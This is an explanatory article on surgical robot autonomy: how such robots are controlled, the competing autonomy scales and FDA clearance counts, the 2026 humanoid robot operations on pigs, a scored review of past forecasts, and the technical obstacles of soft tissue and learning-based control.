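# Why surgical robot autonomy stalled despite confident predictions

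## How surgical robots are controlled, and what the levels of autonomy mean

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that positions or moves a surgical instrument. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first one for sale in 1993, an arm that held the surgeon's camera. The most widely used today is da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive. Surgeons use it to remove prostates, gallbladders and other organs through small cuts. Intuitive (2026) reported that surgeons performed about 3,153,000 operations with da Vinci in 2025, 18% more than the year before. By the end of March 2026, the company counted 11,395 of the machines in place worldwide. A surgeon moves the instruments in every da Vinci operation.

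In the 1990s, some hospitals were already using robots that cut bone in living patients while the surgeon watched. Researchers disagree about why autonomous robots did not become common in surgery even though other robots did. Soft tissue may be too difficult for machines to operate on. Regulators, liability law or surgeons themselves may have held autonomy back. Or autonomy may have already arrived in areas of medicine where nobody used the word. That last view depends heavily on the definition of autonomy, which surgeons, engineers and regulators do not agree on.

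### Teleoperation

In teleoperation, the robot's instruments copy the movements a surgeon makes at a console. For an operation in the abdomen, the team makes a few small cuts, pushes a tube called a trocar through each, and attaches the robot's arms to the tubes. One arm carries a camera that gives a three-dimensional picture. The others carry long, thin instruments with a joint near the tip that bends like a wrist. The surgeon sits at the console, usually in the same room, looking at the picture and holding a handle in each hand.

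Sensors in the handles measure how far and at what angle each of the surgeon's hands has moved. The computer filters out tremor and scales the movement down, so that three centimeters at the handle might become one at the instrument. It then works out how far each joint of the arm must turn to put the instrument's tip where the surgeon wants it. Throughout the movement, the instrument's shaft has to pivot at the point where it enters the body, or it will strain the wound. Engineers call this point the remote center of motion, and purpose-built robots hold it in place through the mechanics of the arm. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the desirable delay between hand and instrument below 150 milliseconds.

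The surgeon decides each movement, and the computer only changes how that movement reaches the tissue. Only signals pass between the console and the arms, so the surgeon can in principle sit in another city. Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, reported that device companies were preparing for surgeons to operate from hundreds of miles away. Remote surgery is a large change for the patient and the hospital, but it doesn't make the robot more autonomous, because the surgeon still makes all the decisions.

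### Semi-active and active robots

With a semi-active robot, the surgeon moves the tool by hand and the machine keeps it within planned limits. Some dental implant robots work this way. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, the clinician holds the drill's handpiece throughout, while a robotic arm steadies it, guides it and restricts where it can go.

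An active robot carries out a planned cut itself while the surgeon watches and can stop it. TSolution One, from the US company Think Surgical, is a successor to the ROBODOC of the 1990s and prepares bone for hip and knee implants. Its software drafts a plan for each patient, which the surgeon reviews and finalizes. The team then matches the plan to the patient's position on the table, a step called registration, and the robot mills the bone to the planned shape. During the milling, the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor.

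These terms are not fully settled. The dental implant paper uses "semi-active" for a robot that drills on its own once the surgeon has brought the arm into the patient's mouth, but by the definitions above that robot is active. Think Surgical also sells TMINI, a hand-held robotic tool for knee surgery that corrects for the movement of the surgeon's hand and has features of both types.

### The scales

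Road vehicles already had a scale of automation when Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed one for medicine that runs from 0 to 5. Most later scales are based on it. The most important one for counting robots is Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), which Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, adapted from work by Yang's group and others.

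| Level | Who does what under LASR | Example from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon works without a robot | A teleoperated robot, even one that scales motion |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement; the robot steadies, filters or restricts it | A robot that keeps the surgeon's tool inside a virtual boundary |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon supplies the plan and starts the task; the robot carries it out | A robot that sews a running suture where the surgeon has indicated |
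| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for this patient; the surgeon picks or revises one; the robot carries it out | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot chooses the plan and, once the surgeon approves, can finish without help | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without needing approval | A robotic surgeon, which in 2017 they called science fiction |

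Researchers often speak of supervised autonomy, in which the machine performs a task by itself while a human watches and can intervene. Supervised autonomy can correspond to any level from 2 to 4 on these scales.

The two columns differ at the lowest levels, which affects how to read statistics about the field. Yang and colleagues put da Vinci at level 0 because its output is simply the surgeon's intended motion. Under LASR it is level 1, because level 0 is reserved for surgery without a robot. A 2024 review, *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, also puts teleoperation at level 0. A statistic showing that most surgical robots have reached "level 1" could easily be mistaken for a first step toward autonomy, when a teleoperated robot is at level 1 under LASR simply because it is a robot.

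The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, took a different approach in a 2017 technical report, IEC/TR 60601-4-1. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the report describes a machine's degree of autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. With TSolution One, software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it, and both robot and surgeon monitor the result. This description is longer than a single level number, but it makes clear that the robot did not decide to operate on the knee. Lee's group used the same four functions to define its levels, but combined them into one number.

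### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues set out to grade the autonomy of every surgical robot that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older machines that gained a new clearance in that time. They downloaded the agency's records for the two routes by which these devices reach the US market, searched its database of device identifiers, and screened 37,981 records by hand. They then read the remaining 6,445 documents in full and grouped filings for the same product, which left 49 robots. They graded each robot by its most autonomous function.

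Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were rated level 1, four level 2, and three level 3, the highest level any reached. The three at level 3 do fairly narrow jobs: TSolution One mills bone, Mona Lisa plans prostate biopsies and positions the needle guide, and ARTAS harvests hair follicles for transplants.

The dates in the review only weakly support the "trends toward greater autonomy" described in its abstract. The FDA first cleared the level 3 robots Mona Lisa and ARTAS in 2011 and TSolution One in 2015, and no new robot reached that level in the next eight years. The movement toward greater autonomy is all at level 2, where three of the four robots arrived in 2017 or later. One of those is Senhance, a teleoperated robot. Lee's group credits it with automated camera control and software that recognizes anatomy, but the surgeon still moves its instruments.

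This count has limitations. One researcher screened the filings and sorted them into products, partly using manufacturers' websites, where companies have reason to describe their machines favorably. The review covers only the United States and leaves out robots that deliver radiation, because they make no incision. It also counts models, so a robot that surgeons use millions of times a year counts as much as one that few hospitals own. If the count were weighted by operations, the share of surgery under a surgeon's continuous control would probably be well above 86%.

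People still use the 2024 figures. *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* (December 2025) and the review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (January 2026) both rely on them. The thoracic review repeats that 6% of robots have reached level 3, but its description of level 3 doesn't match the three robots that make up that 6%. It says level 3 robots can suture or manipulate tissue on their own under supervision, and none of the three does either.

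### Where the scales disagree

Sources disagree on how much autonomy a robot has when it cuts bone according to a plan while the surgeon watches. Lee's group grades TSolution One at level 3, because software proposes the plan and the surgeon approves it. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns level 2 to dental robots that prepare the bone by themselves from a plan made before surgery. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call robotic milling "a level-4 action on tissue". The FDA first cleared TSolution One in 2015, and since that year it has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical device". According to Lee, the agency chose those words to stress that no cleared system has any autonomy, since all of them need the surgeon's direct and continuous control.

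Similar actions are therefore rated level 2, 3, 4 or given no level at all, partly because the raters consider different things. Lee's group asks who drafted the plan, whereas Gumbs and colleagues ask whether a hand or a machine removes the tissue. Who removes the tissue is a good question, but the answer doesn't put a milling robot at level 4 under the published definitions. Yang's level 4 requires a robot that makes medical decisions, and LASR's requires one that chooses the plan and adjusts it along the way. Gumbs and colleagues describe the milling as a programmed sequence that starts after the surgeon has validated the plan. The FDA's term, by contrast, understates the robot's autonomy, because a surgeon watching a robot mill a femur can stop it but doesn't continuously control its movements.

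Whether autonomy stalled depends on the scale used. Under the FDA's term, autonomy in surgery had not started, but Gumbs's group argues that medicine has already accepted autonomous devices without calling them that. It lists lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that aim radiation at brain tumors, and the pacemaker, which it places at level 5 "in all but name".

The pacemaker also shows that the scale doesn't account for the size of the task. It senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved, so judged only on independence, it deserves its 5. But Yang's level 5 was a machine that could perform an entire operation, perhaps any operation in a general surgeon's repertoire. The scale therefore gives the same rating to a device that times electrical pulses and one that could remove a tumor.

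A robot's level can also depend more on who made the plan than on what the robot does to the patient. Lee's review includes two robots used on the prostate. AquaBeam removes tissue with a robotically controlled jet of water, following a treatment map completed beforehand, and gets level 2. Mona Lisa gets level 3 because it proposes where to take biopsies, although it only moves a needle guide into position. The levels don't rank risk either. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure and that levels of autonomy do not capture all of it.

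Nagy and Haidegger propose to fix this with two more scales, each from 1 to 5. One grades the surroundings, from a training board up to a living body whose soft tissue moves and changes shape. The other grades the task, from moving rings between pegs, a standard exercise for trainees, up to stopping acute bleeding, which takes anatomical knowledge and the ability to anticipate what will happen next. Together, the three numbers distinguish a laboratory robot that moves rings unaided from one that completes a task inside a patient, even if both have the same autonomy level. A July 2026 review, *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, proposes reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan and execute; what the software recommends; how far the work can proceed without human input; and who approves risky actions and answers for them. The three-number system omits the last item, which is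 the one that would matter in court. Neither proposal has replaced the single number so far.

### The humanoid operations of 2026

In July 2026, news outlets reported that humanoid robots had operated on live animals for the first time. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) credits the robots in its headline, but the article says that surgeons guided them. The surgeons were teleoperating robots whose arms are unusual for surgery.

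A team at the University of California San Diego fitted the wrists of a Unitree G1, a general-purpose humanoid about five feet tall, with adapters for hand-held surgical instruments. A surgeon wore a headset that showed the camera's picture and steered the instruments from a console with handles and a foot pedal, using scaled motion as da Vinci does. The humanoid has no mechanical pivot to protect the wound, so software kept each instrument's shaft turning about its port. The robot located the ports using the camera in its head and printed markers.

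Liang and colleagues first measured the system on the bench. The delay from hand to instrument was about 156 milliseconds, just over the desirable limit. The instrument tip strayed by 1.3 millimeters on average when commanded to trace a straight line. On a circle 80 millimeters across, it was off by about 10 millimeters, compared with roughly 1 millimeter for surgical robots already in clinical use. Thirteen surgeons then moved pegs across a training board. They averaged 118 seconds with a da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held wristed instruments.

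One senior surgeon, working from the console, then removed the gallbladders of two pigs. The surgeon spent 56 minutes operating the controls in the first case and 32 in the second. The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first case and four in the second, partly because the pigs' breathing and a slow drift of the robot's base kept moving the pivot points. The second pig had a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. Neither operation had to be fully converted to conventional surgery, but no clip applier fitted the robot, so the team moved one robotic arm aside and clipped the duct and artery by ordinary laparoscopy. The second case may have been faster because of practice or because the gallbladder was easier to remove, and two operations by one surgeon are too few to tell which.

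UC San Diego's statement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, says that two humanoids performed the second operation side by side. But according to the paper, a second robot held the camera and pulled tissue aside briefly in the first operation, and a human assistant did most of that work in both. The statement also quotes one of the surgeons as saying that the humanoid is just as precise as a specialized surgical robot. The bench tests do not support that claim, although a surgeon watching the picture can correct errors that a robot tracing a preset circle cannot.

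An earlier test used the same model of humanoid in the simpler role of assistant. In February, *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) reported that a teleoperated G1 had held the endoscope while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses. The paper acknowledged that the person controlling the robot had done all the thinking.

These humanoids are at level 0 on Yang's scale and level 1 under LASR, the same as da Vinci. They matter for cost, floor space (the G1 weighs 60 pounds and a specialized system about 1,800) and perhaps surgery in places that will never buy a da Vinci. They have so far added nothing to autonomy, though their makers want them to. Michael Yip, a senior author on the paper, told UC San Diego that one goal is "to develop the autonomous surgical assistant". Cho's group noted that claims of humanoids capable of surgery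 within years were already part of mainstream discussion.

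## What was predicted, and how the predictions have fared

Elon Musk made the boldest of those claims in January 2026, when he said that Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, would surpass the best human surgeons within three years. He added that applying to medical school was now "pointless". *Three Years to Redundancy?* (Future Medicine, 2026), written by a surgical trainee, responds to that remark. Musk's claim about Optimus is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, but medical school would become pointless only if hospitals and patients also chose to use them. Robots can become capable of a task without being used for it, as happened with bone milling, and forecasters have often treated capability as if it guaranteed use.

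### ROBODOC and the Trauma Pod

In the 1990s people were optimistic about a machine that already worked. Pransky (1997), in *ROBODOC*, presented the bone-milling robot as a "success story". Surgeons in six hospitals had used it on more than 850 patients, and its maker, Integrated Surgical Systems, had just listed on NASDAQ. The FDA had approved the company's planning workstation but not yet the robot. ROBODOC did not become routine, but "success story" described the robot's status at the time and set no deadline against which to check it.

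The US military did set deadlines. In March 2005 its research agency, DARPA, awarded $12 million to a group led by SRI International, the nonprofit laboratory whose earlier work led to da Vinci, to develop a "trauma pod" in which robots would operate on wounded soldiers. A promotional video showed this happening under enemy fire. But SRI's researchers cautioned that the pod was at least a decade away from any battlefield, according to NBC News' *Pentagon invests in battlefield surgeon robots*. In the first two years, they aimed to have a surgeon stitch together two of a pig's blood vessels remotely. The University of Washington (2005), one of the partners, described the pod as a portable bay just large enough for the patient, with a single remote surgeon operating.

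DARPA's management was more confident. Sofge, who covered the agency's conference in August 2007, reported that Brett Giroir, director of its Defense Sciences Office, had promised troops a prototype within two years. Giroir gave 2011 to 2013 as a "very rough estimate" for full production. Robots in the pod would insert breathing tubes and intravenous lines by themselves, while a distant surgeon directed the scalpel. At the time of the conference, the system filled a laboratory and had treated a mannequin.

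A year later Belfiore (2008) visited SRI and wrote that the first phase had given an "unqualified" yes to the question of whether a robot could treat soldiers on the battlefield. The next step was to remove the remote surgeon by fully automating several of the most essential trauma operations. SRI's own paper, *Trauma Pod*, supports the narrower conclusion that a surgeon could teleoperate a robot through selected procedures on an artificial patient, with autonomous robots assisting.

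No pod was in the field by the dates Giroir gave. SRI's *From the home front to the battlefield, providing access to lifesaving care* now describes the project as a demonstration. DARPA has since started another program, MASH. According to I-Connect007's *DARPA*, it will run for three years, first combining sensors and robots to find bleeding in the torso and then developing software to stop the bleeding. The Debrief calls that degree of autonomy a dramatic leap from today's hospital robots.

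The pod's failure to arrive is weak evidence about whether robots can perform surgery on their own, because the promises that gave dates still had a surgeon doing the operating. Some of the obstacles SRI listed in 2005 were also unrelated to handling tissue. The pod had to survive combat, and it needed a wireless link that had no delay and did not reveal its position.

### The "surgical singularity"

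*The Surgical Singularity Is Approaching*, published in Scientific American in about 2018, predicted that autonomous robots "may soon" perform complex soft-tissue procedures faster, more accurately and with fewer complications than people. The prediction was based on a 2016 experiment in which a robot called STAR joined pieces of intestine in living animals and outperformed surgeons at certain tasks. According to the article, if human trials confirmed the advantage, demand from hospitals would drive prices down, and the "singularity" would come once robots were capable, cheap and technically superior.

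The forecast uses "may", "soon" and "if", so no outcome could prove it wrong. The argument about price is easier to test. The essay compares surgical robots to genome sequencing, whose cost fell from $100 million per genome in 2001 to $1,000 by 2017. But in 2005, when about 300 hospitals had a da Vinci robot, NBC News put its price at $1.3 million, and the essay gives a price of $1 million to $2.5 million for a surgical robot. Surgeons' demand for robots grew enormously in those years, but the machines did not become cheap.

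### Musk's deadlines

In April 2025, Elon Musk predicted on X that robots would surpass good surgeons within "a few years" and the best surgeons within "~5 years", or by about 2030 (Fox Business, *Elon Musk predicts robots will outshine even the best surgeons*). His evidence was that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, uses a robot to insert electrodes because no human has the required speed and precision.

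Nine months later, Musk brought the date forward in a podcast interview. It came out on January 6, 2026, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* (2026). The Independent reported that he said "three years at scale", with probably more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. That would be January 2029, although a Lifeboat Foundation summary of the podcast gives three to five years. According to the summary, he reasoned that AI software, AI chips and the dexterity of robots' hands are all improving exponentially, and that every robot would learn from the cases of all the others.

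Neither deadline has passed, so neither prediction has failed, but Musk's earlier dates for Optimus give some reason for doubt. The Independent reports that he showed prototypes in 2022 and suggested that production models could be available in 2023, then in 2024 gave 2026 as the target for sales. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told the paper that widespread use of robots for major surgery would be "impossible for many, many years". Caplan was talking about use, so he could be right even if Musk is right about what the robots can do.

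The remark about medical school will take the longest to judge. A student who started at an American medical school in 2026 would finish training as a general surgeon in 2035 at the earliest, after four years of school and at least five of residency. Even if Optimus outperforms every surgeon in 2029, that training will have been a waste of time only if hospitals have little work for surgeons in the late 2030s.

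### The cautious forecasts

In December 2018, around the time of the "singularity" essay, a commission set up by the Royal College of Surgeons of England published its view of the next 20 years. According to the college's summary, *Surgery set to be transformed for millions of patients* (2018), the commission did not expect autonomous robots to replace surgeons, because operations are too complex and unpredictable. A surgeons' college has an interest in that conclusion. The commission did expect smaller and probably cheaper robots from 2019, and wider use within a few years in gynecological, colorectal and cardiothoracic surgery. Future Medicine's account of British hospitals in 2026 supports the prediction for gynecological and colorectal surgery but does not mention cardiothoracic surgery.

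The most precise forecasts come from AI researchers. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues have asked them in three surveys when machines will be able to do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than people can. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) responded. The team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% for surgeons in 2053, compared with 2027 for truck drivers and 2031 for retail salespeople. The median forecast for surgeons was 31 years away among researchers who had studied in Asia, 41 in North America and 46 in Europe.

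The later rounds explicitly separated capability from use. AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption", and gave the same instruction in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared all three rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025. The date AI researchers forecast for automating surgeons' work moved later between 2016 and 2022. It moved earlier in 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, but remained later than the 2016 forecast.

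In one version of the question, the shift from 2022 to 2023 was about six years, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 11.6 years. The size of the shift is uncertain, also because the team tested 39 forecasts for such shifts, and chance alone would make about two of them look as significant as this one.

The 2023 answers also contradict each other. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. That includes surgery, yet their date for surgeons was later than 2053. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, gives several possible reasons why forecasts for occupations are later than those for tasks. One is that people asked about occupations may have been thinking of adoption, despite being told not to. If so, the surgeon forecasts are partly about use, and researchers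 may expect machines to be capable of surgery sooner than those dates.

The 2022 survey round put the chance that machines could do a surgeon's job within 50 years at roughly 50%. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) misstated this as a projection that half of surgeries and surgeons' roles may be automated.

### The score so far

| Forecast | Capability or use | Can anyone check it? | Due | Result by December 2026 |
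|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pransky, 1997: ROBODOC is a success story | Use | No, it has no date | None | Cannot be scored |
| SRI researchers, 2005: Trauma Pod at least a decade from battle | Use | Yes | 2015 | Right |
| Giroir, 2007: prototype with troops in two years | Use | Yes | 2009 | Wrong |
| Giroir, 2007: full production, roughly 2011 to 2013 | Use | Yes | 2013 | Wrong |
| Scientific American, about 2018: robots may soon surpass surgeons and become cheap | Both | No, "soon" has no limit | None | Cannot be scored |
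| Royal College of Surgeons commission, 2018: autonomous robots will not replace surgeons | Use, because of limited capability | Yes | 2038 | Not due, holding so far |
| AI researchers, 2016: even odds that machines can do a surgeon's job | Capability | Partly, since it is a probability | 2053 | Not due |
| Musk, April 2025: robots surpass the best surgeons | Capability | Partly, he named no test | About 2030 | Not due |
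| Musk, January 2026: the same, with more robot surgeons than human ones | Capability and supply | Partly, robots are easy to count | January 2029 | Not due |
| Musk, January 2026: medical school is pointless | Use | Only loosely | Mid-2030s or later | Not due |

Only the Trauma Pod forecasts have reached their target dates, and they were mainly about a teleoperated system. The popular picture of autonomous surgery repeatedly missing deadlines is therefore hard to document. Much of the optimism was real, but the optimists rarely gave dates. The forecasts in this section are also ones that people remembered or reporters chose to print, so they don't show what a typical surgeon or engineer expected.

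### Why the forecasts went wrong

Giroir promised soldiers a prototype before the pod had treated a living animal. Sofge noted that the team would still have to wound and repair at least one anesthetized pig before any deployment. The "singularity" essay also generalizes from one robot's results in animals to complex surgery. A demonstration shows that a system worked under conditions its builders chose, but gives little idea of how many other conditions it will face in a hospital. Builders often know this, and SRI's researchers, who had to make the pod work, were far more cautious than the agency funding it.

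In his argument from Neuralink, Musk treats one step of an operation as if it were the whole. The robot inserts threads too fine for a human hand, which makes it better than any surgeon at that step, but this doesn't show that a robot could choose the patient, open the skull and deal with unexpected bleeding. Placing the threads well also doesn't guarantee that the treatment works. Fox Business cites a report that only about 15% of them were still in place in the first patient, though Neuralink saw no such retraction in the second. Musk's better example is laser eye surgery. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that he wouldn't want even the steadiest ophthalmologist to reshape his eye with a hand-held laser. Machines did take over the cutting there, but it is a single planned action on an exposed surface.

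The assumption that surgical robots will be used once they are capable enough is the hardest of these errors to notice, because forecasters usually leave it unstated. In the "singularity" essay, successful trials lead to demand and demand leads to low prices, while regulation, insurance and ethics appear near the end as matters for further work. Future Medicine's trainee asks whether hospitals would adopt a robot that could reliably do every stage of an operation, and answers that nobody has settled who is accountable for its mistakes. The trainee also cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would soon replace radiologists. Hinton has since conceded that he was wrong about the timing.

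### The optimists' reply

Optimists can answer that this record reflects older technology. ROBODOC followed a plan cut by cut, and engineers designed STAR's sensing and control for particular tasks, so success at one operation did little to help automate the next. Since 2023, surgical robotics researchers have turned increasingly to imitation learning, which uses recordings of humans performing a task to train a robot to choose its next movement from what it senses. If engineers can collect recordings of a new operation, they don't have to write new instructions for it, and surgeons already perform millions of operations a year through machines that could record them. One such system, SRT-H, clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It did so without human help, although the organs were no longer in a living body.

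The optimists' argument about learning is a strong reply to predictions of failure based only on earlier failed forecasts. If learning works as they expect, each additional operation should take less engineering than the last, and progress could be much faster than it was between ROBODOC and STAR. The surveys would also be a poor guide, since the latest dates from 2023. But better learning addresses only the errors about capability. Before Musk's robots could pool experience from operating on patients, hospitals would have to be willing to let them operate.

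## The view that soft tissue was too hard for machines

Many engineers who build autonomous surgical robots think autonomy stalled mainly because the machines could not do the work. Robots could mill bone in the 1990s because bone is unusually easy for a machine to work with, but most surgery involves organs, vessels and other soft tissue. If these engineers are right, autonomy should spread once robots can handle soft tissue.

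### Why bone is easier

Bone shows up clearly on a CT scan and keeps its shape when a tool touches it, so a surgeon can plan the whole cut before the operation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now?* (2025), the medical roboticist Pierre Dupont compares cutting bone to machining and calls it "a dumb form of automation" because the robot only follows a plan.

The robot must still locate the bone on the operating table. The team can touch a probe to landmarks on the bone's surface, and software then aligns those points with the scan. Six numbers describe where a rigid object is, three for position and three for rotation, so a few well-spread points are enough to align it. The alignment stays correct as long as the bone keeps still or a tracker fixed to it records its movement.

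Even this can go wrong. *Use of image‐guided robotic‐assisted drilling for transcondylar screw placement*, a veterinary study, found a systematic registration error when a robot drilled the upper foreleg bones of dogs. The team had taken landmarks only near the elbow, which probably gave the robot a poor estimate of the bone's rotation. Both proposed remedies, taking more landmarks or attaching a tracker to the bone, are simple.

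### What goes wrong in the abdomen

A liver has no fixed shape to match to a scan. Tilting the patient and inflating the abdomen with carbon dioxide, both routine in keyhole surgery, can move and reshape it before the surgeon cuts anything, according to *Towards Autonomous Robotic Minimally Invasive Ultrasound Scanning and Vessel Reconstruction*. Six numbers for position and orientation can't describe the resulting error, because each part of the organ can move differently. Organs are also attached to their neighbors, and *Intuition-guided Reinforcement Learning for Soft Tissue Manipulation with Unknown Constraints* notes that pulling and cutting can change those connections. Tissue may therefore respond differently to the same pull a minute later.

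Software can match the visible surface of an organ to a scan, but *How molecular imaging will enable robotic precision surgery* warns that it may misplace deeper structures. Surgeons have this problem too. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) write that surgeons removing a kidney tumor commonly mark its edge with ultrasound, then continue by eye and from their mental picture of the scan. Repeating the ultrasound takes time while the kidney's blood supply is clamped, and the cuts open air gaps that spoil the image. As the surgeon works underneath the tumor, the margin of healthy tissue around it can hide it completely.

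The camera image is often poor. Blood and the smoke from electric cutting tools obscure the view, instruments pass in front of the tissue, and wet surfaces reflect the light. According to *Deformable State Estimation for Autonomous Surgical Tissue Retraction Under Partial Observability* (2026), a robot deciding how to pull tissue aside must work from sparse, noisy observations of the surface.

Depth is particularly hard to measure with a stereo endoscope because its two lenses sit close together. Software estimates depth from how far each point shifts between the two lenses' pictures. For lenses a distance B apart, with focal length f measured in pixels, a shift of d pixels means a depth of z = fB/d. An error of δ pixels in measuring that shift causes a depth error of about z²δ/(fB). Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and the tissue is 100 millimeters away. A one-pixel error then misplaces the tissue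 by 2 millimeters if the lenses are 5 millimeters apart, but by less than 0.2 millimeters if they are 60 millimeters apart, roughly the spacing of human eyes.

*Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching errors are also common, because organ surfaces are often smooth or repetitive. The tissue is often less than 10 centimeters from the camera, too close for most other depth sensors. Laboratories have helped their robots by mounting extra cameras on the instruments, but the instruments then don't fit through the trocar.

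Most surgical robots also long lacked a sense of touch. The da Vinci gained force feedback only recently, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026). Dupont says experienced surgeons have a mental model of how hard they can squeeze tissue and how it will deform. At a console they can judge force from how the tissue stretches, but software has to learn to do this. Liu, Wei and colleagues had no convenient way to measure the force on the tissue their robot was pulling, so in *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026) they trained a network on simulated sheets of masses and springs to estimate it. They used the estimate to limit how hard the robot pulled.

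Anatomy also varies between patients, and scarring, inflammation and tumors distort it further. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* attributes most of the difficulty to anatomy, which it compares to the road in autonomous driving. The problems it lists include breathing, gut movement and the similar textures of different organs.

Some soft-tissue procedures, however, are easier to automate than others. Dupont considers procedures inside blood vessels, including heart valve repair by catheter, good candidates because their geometry is much simpler than that of abdominal surgery.

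### Planning, simulation and imitation

Engineers have tried three main ways to get robots to handle soft tissue. The oldest is engineered planning, in which programmers specify how the robot should find the tissue, calculate a path and follow it. STAR, the robot that stitched pig intestine, worked this way. According to The Robot Report, its 2022 operation required specially marked tissue, a highly controlled environment and a rigid plan. Axel Krieger, who led the work, compared STAR's approach to driving along a carefully mapped route.

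An engineer can inspect a programmed plan to see why the robot moved as it did. But *SurgAM* (2026) notes that systems that track markers or match anatomy to an earlier scan are vulnerable when tissue deforms unexpectedly. Kilmer and colleagues kept the programmed sequence but changed how the robot locates the tissue, which is where such systems usually fail. After each stage of cutting, a neural network infers the shape of the whole kidney, including the hidden tumor, from the visible surface, and the robot uses that shape to plan its next cut. The robot removed eight tumors with clear margins, but the kidneys were hydrogel models exposed on a bench, and each patient's anatomy needs its own network.

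Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using a score for each result. Researchers cannot train the policy on patients, so they train it in a simulator, and soft tissue is hard to simulate. *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the computing power needed as a major challenge. *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (2026) reports that a standard method became unstable at the level of detail the team needed, so they used another.

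Policies that work in a simulator may also fail outside it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *SimRetract* for a robot that takes over a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. Their policy learned by imitating a scripted expert in the simulator, but policies trained by reinforcement learning face the same gap. They trained eight versions and tested each 50 times in simulation and 50 times on a real robot with a model abdomen. The versions' success rates at grasping the retractor ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% on the real robot.

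The only difference between the worst and best versions was that the worst received the whole camera image, while the best received an image with everything except the retractor blacked out. The worst version scored 6 percentage points lower than the best in simulation and 68 points lower in reality. A developer looking only at the simulated results would have had little reason to expect the failure. The best version scored just 4 points lower in reality than in simulation, so good design can nearly close the gap between the two for some tasks. But this was a favorable case, because the robot had to grasp a rigid metal tool and the simulator contained no deformable tissue.

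Imitation learning does not require anyone to specify how tissue behaves, but one early obstacle was the da Vinci robot's imprecise joint sensors, which can record an instrument's position incorrectly. In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, Kim, Zhao and Schmidgall addressed this problem by training the policy to predict how far to move from the current position instead of where to go.

A more basic problem is drift. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explained in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that makes one mistake may reach a situation no expert demonstrated, where it is likely to make another. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that if a policy chooses wrongly with probability ε at each of H decisions, its expected shortfall against the expert can grow as fast as εH², up to a maximum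 of H. This is because it makes about εH mistakes, and each can spoil up to H later decisions. At a 1% error rate, the limit reaches its maximum after 100 decisions, which take 200 seconds for a robot that chooses a new movement every two seconds.

This is a worst case, in which the policy can never recover, so engineers can reduce drift by teaching it to. Wang and colleagues nudged their simulated arm off course and added examples of it returning to the retractor. The real robot then kept the wound properly open in 78% of trials, compared with 34% without those examples. But recovery examples didn't make up for a lack of variety. A version trained with them on half as many grasp positions succeeded in only 18% of trials.

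### How errors add up over an operation

A robot can fail at whole surgical steps as well as drift in its moment-to-moment decisions. SRT-H, the imitation-learning robot that clipped and cut pig gallbladder ducts and arteries, had to complete 17 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the procedure, the procedure succeeds only 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. For the procedure to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 1,700 attempts.

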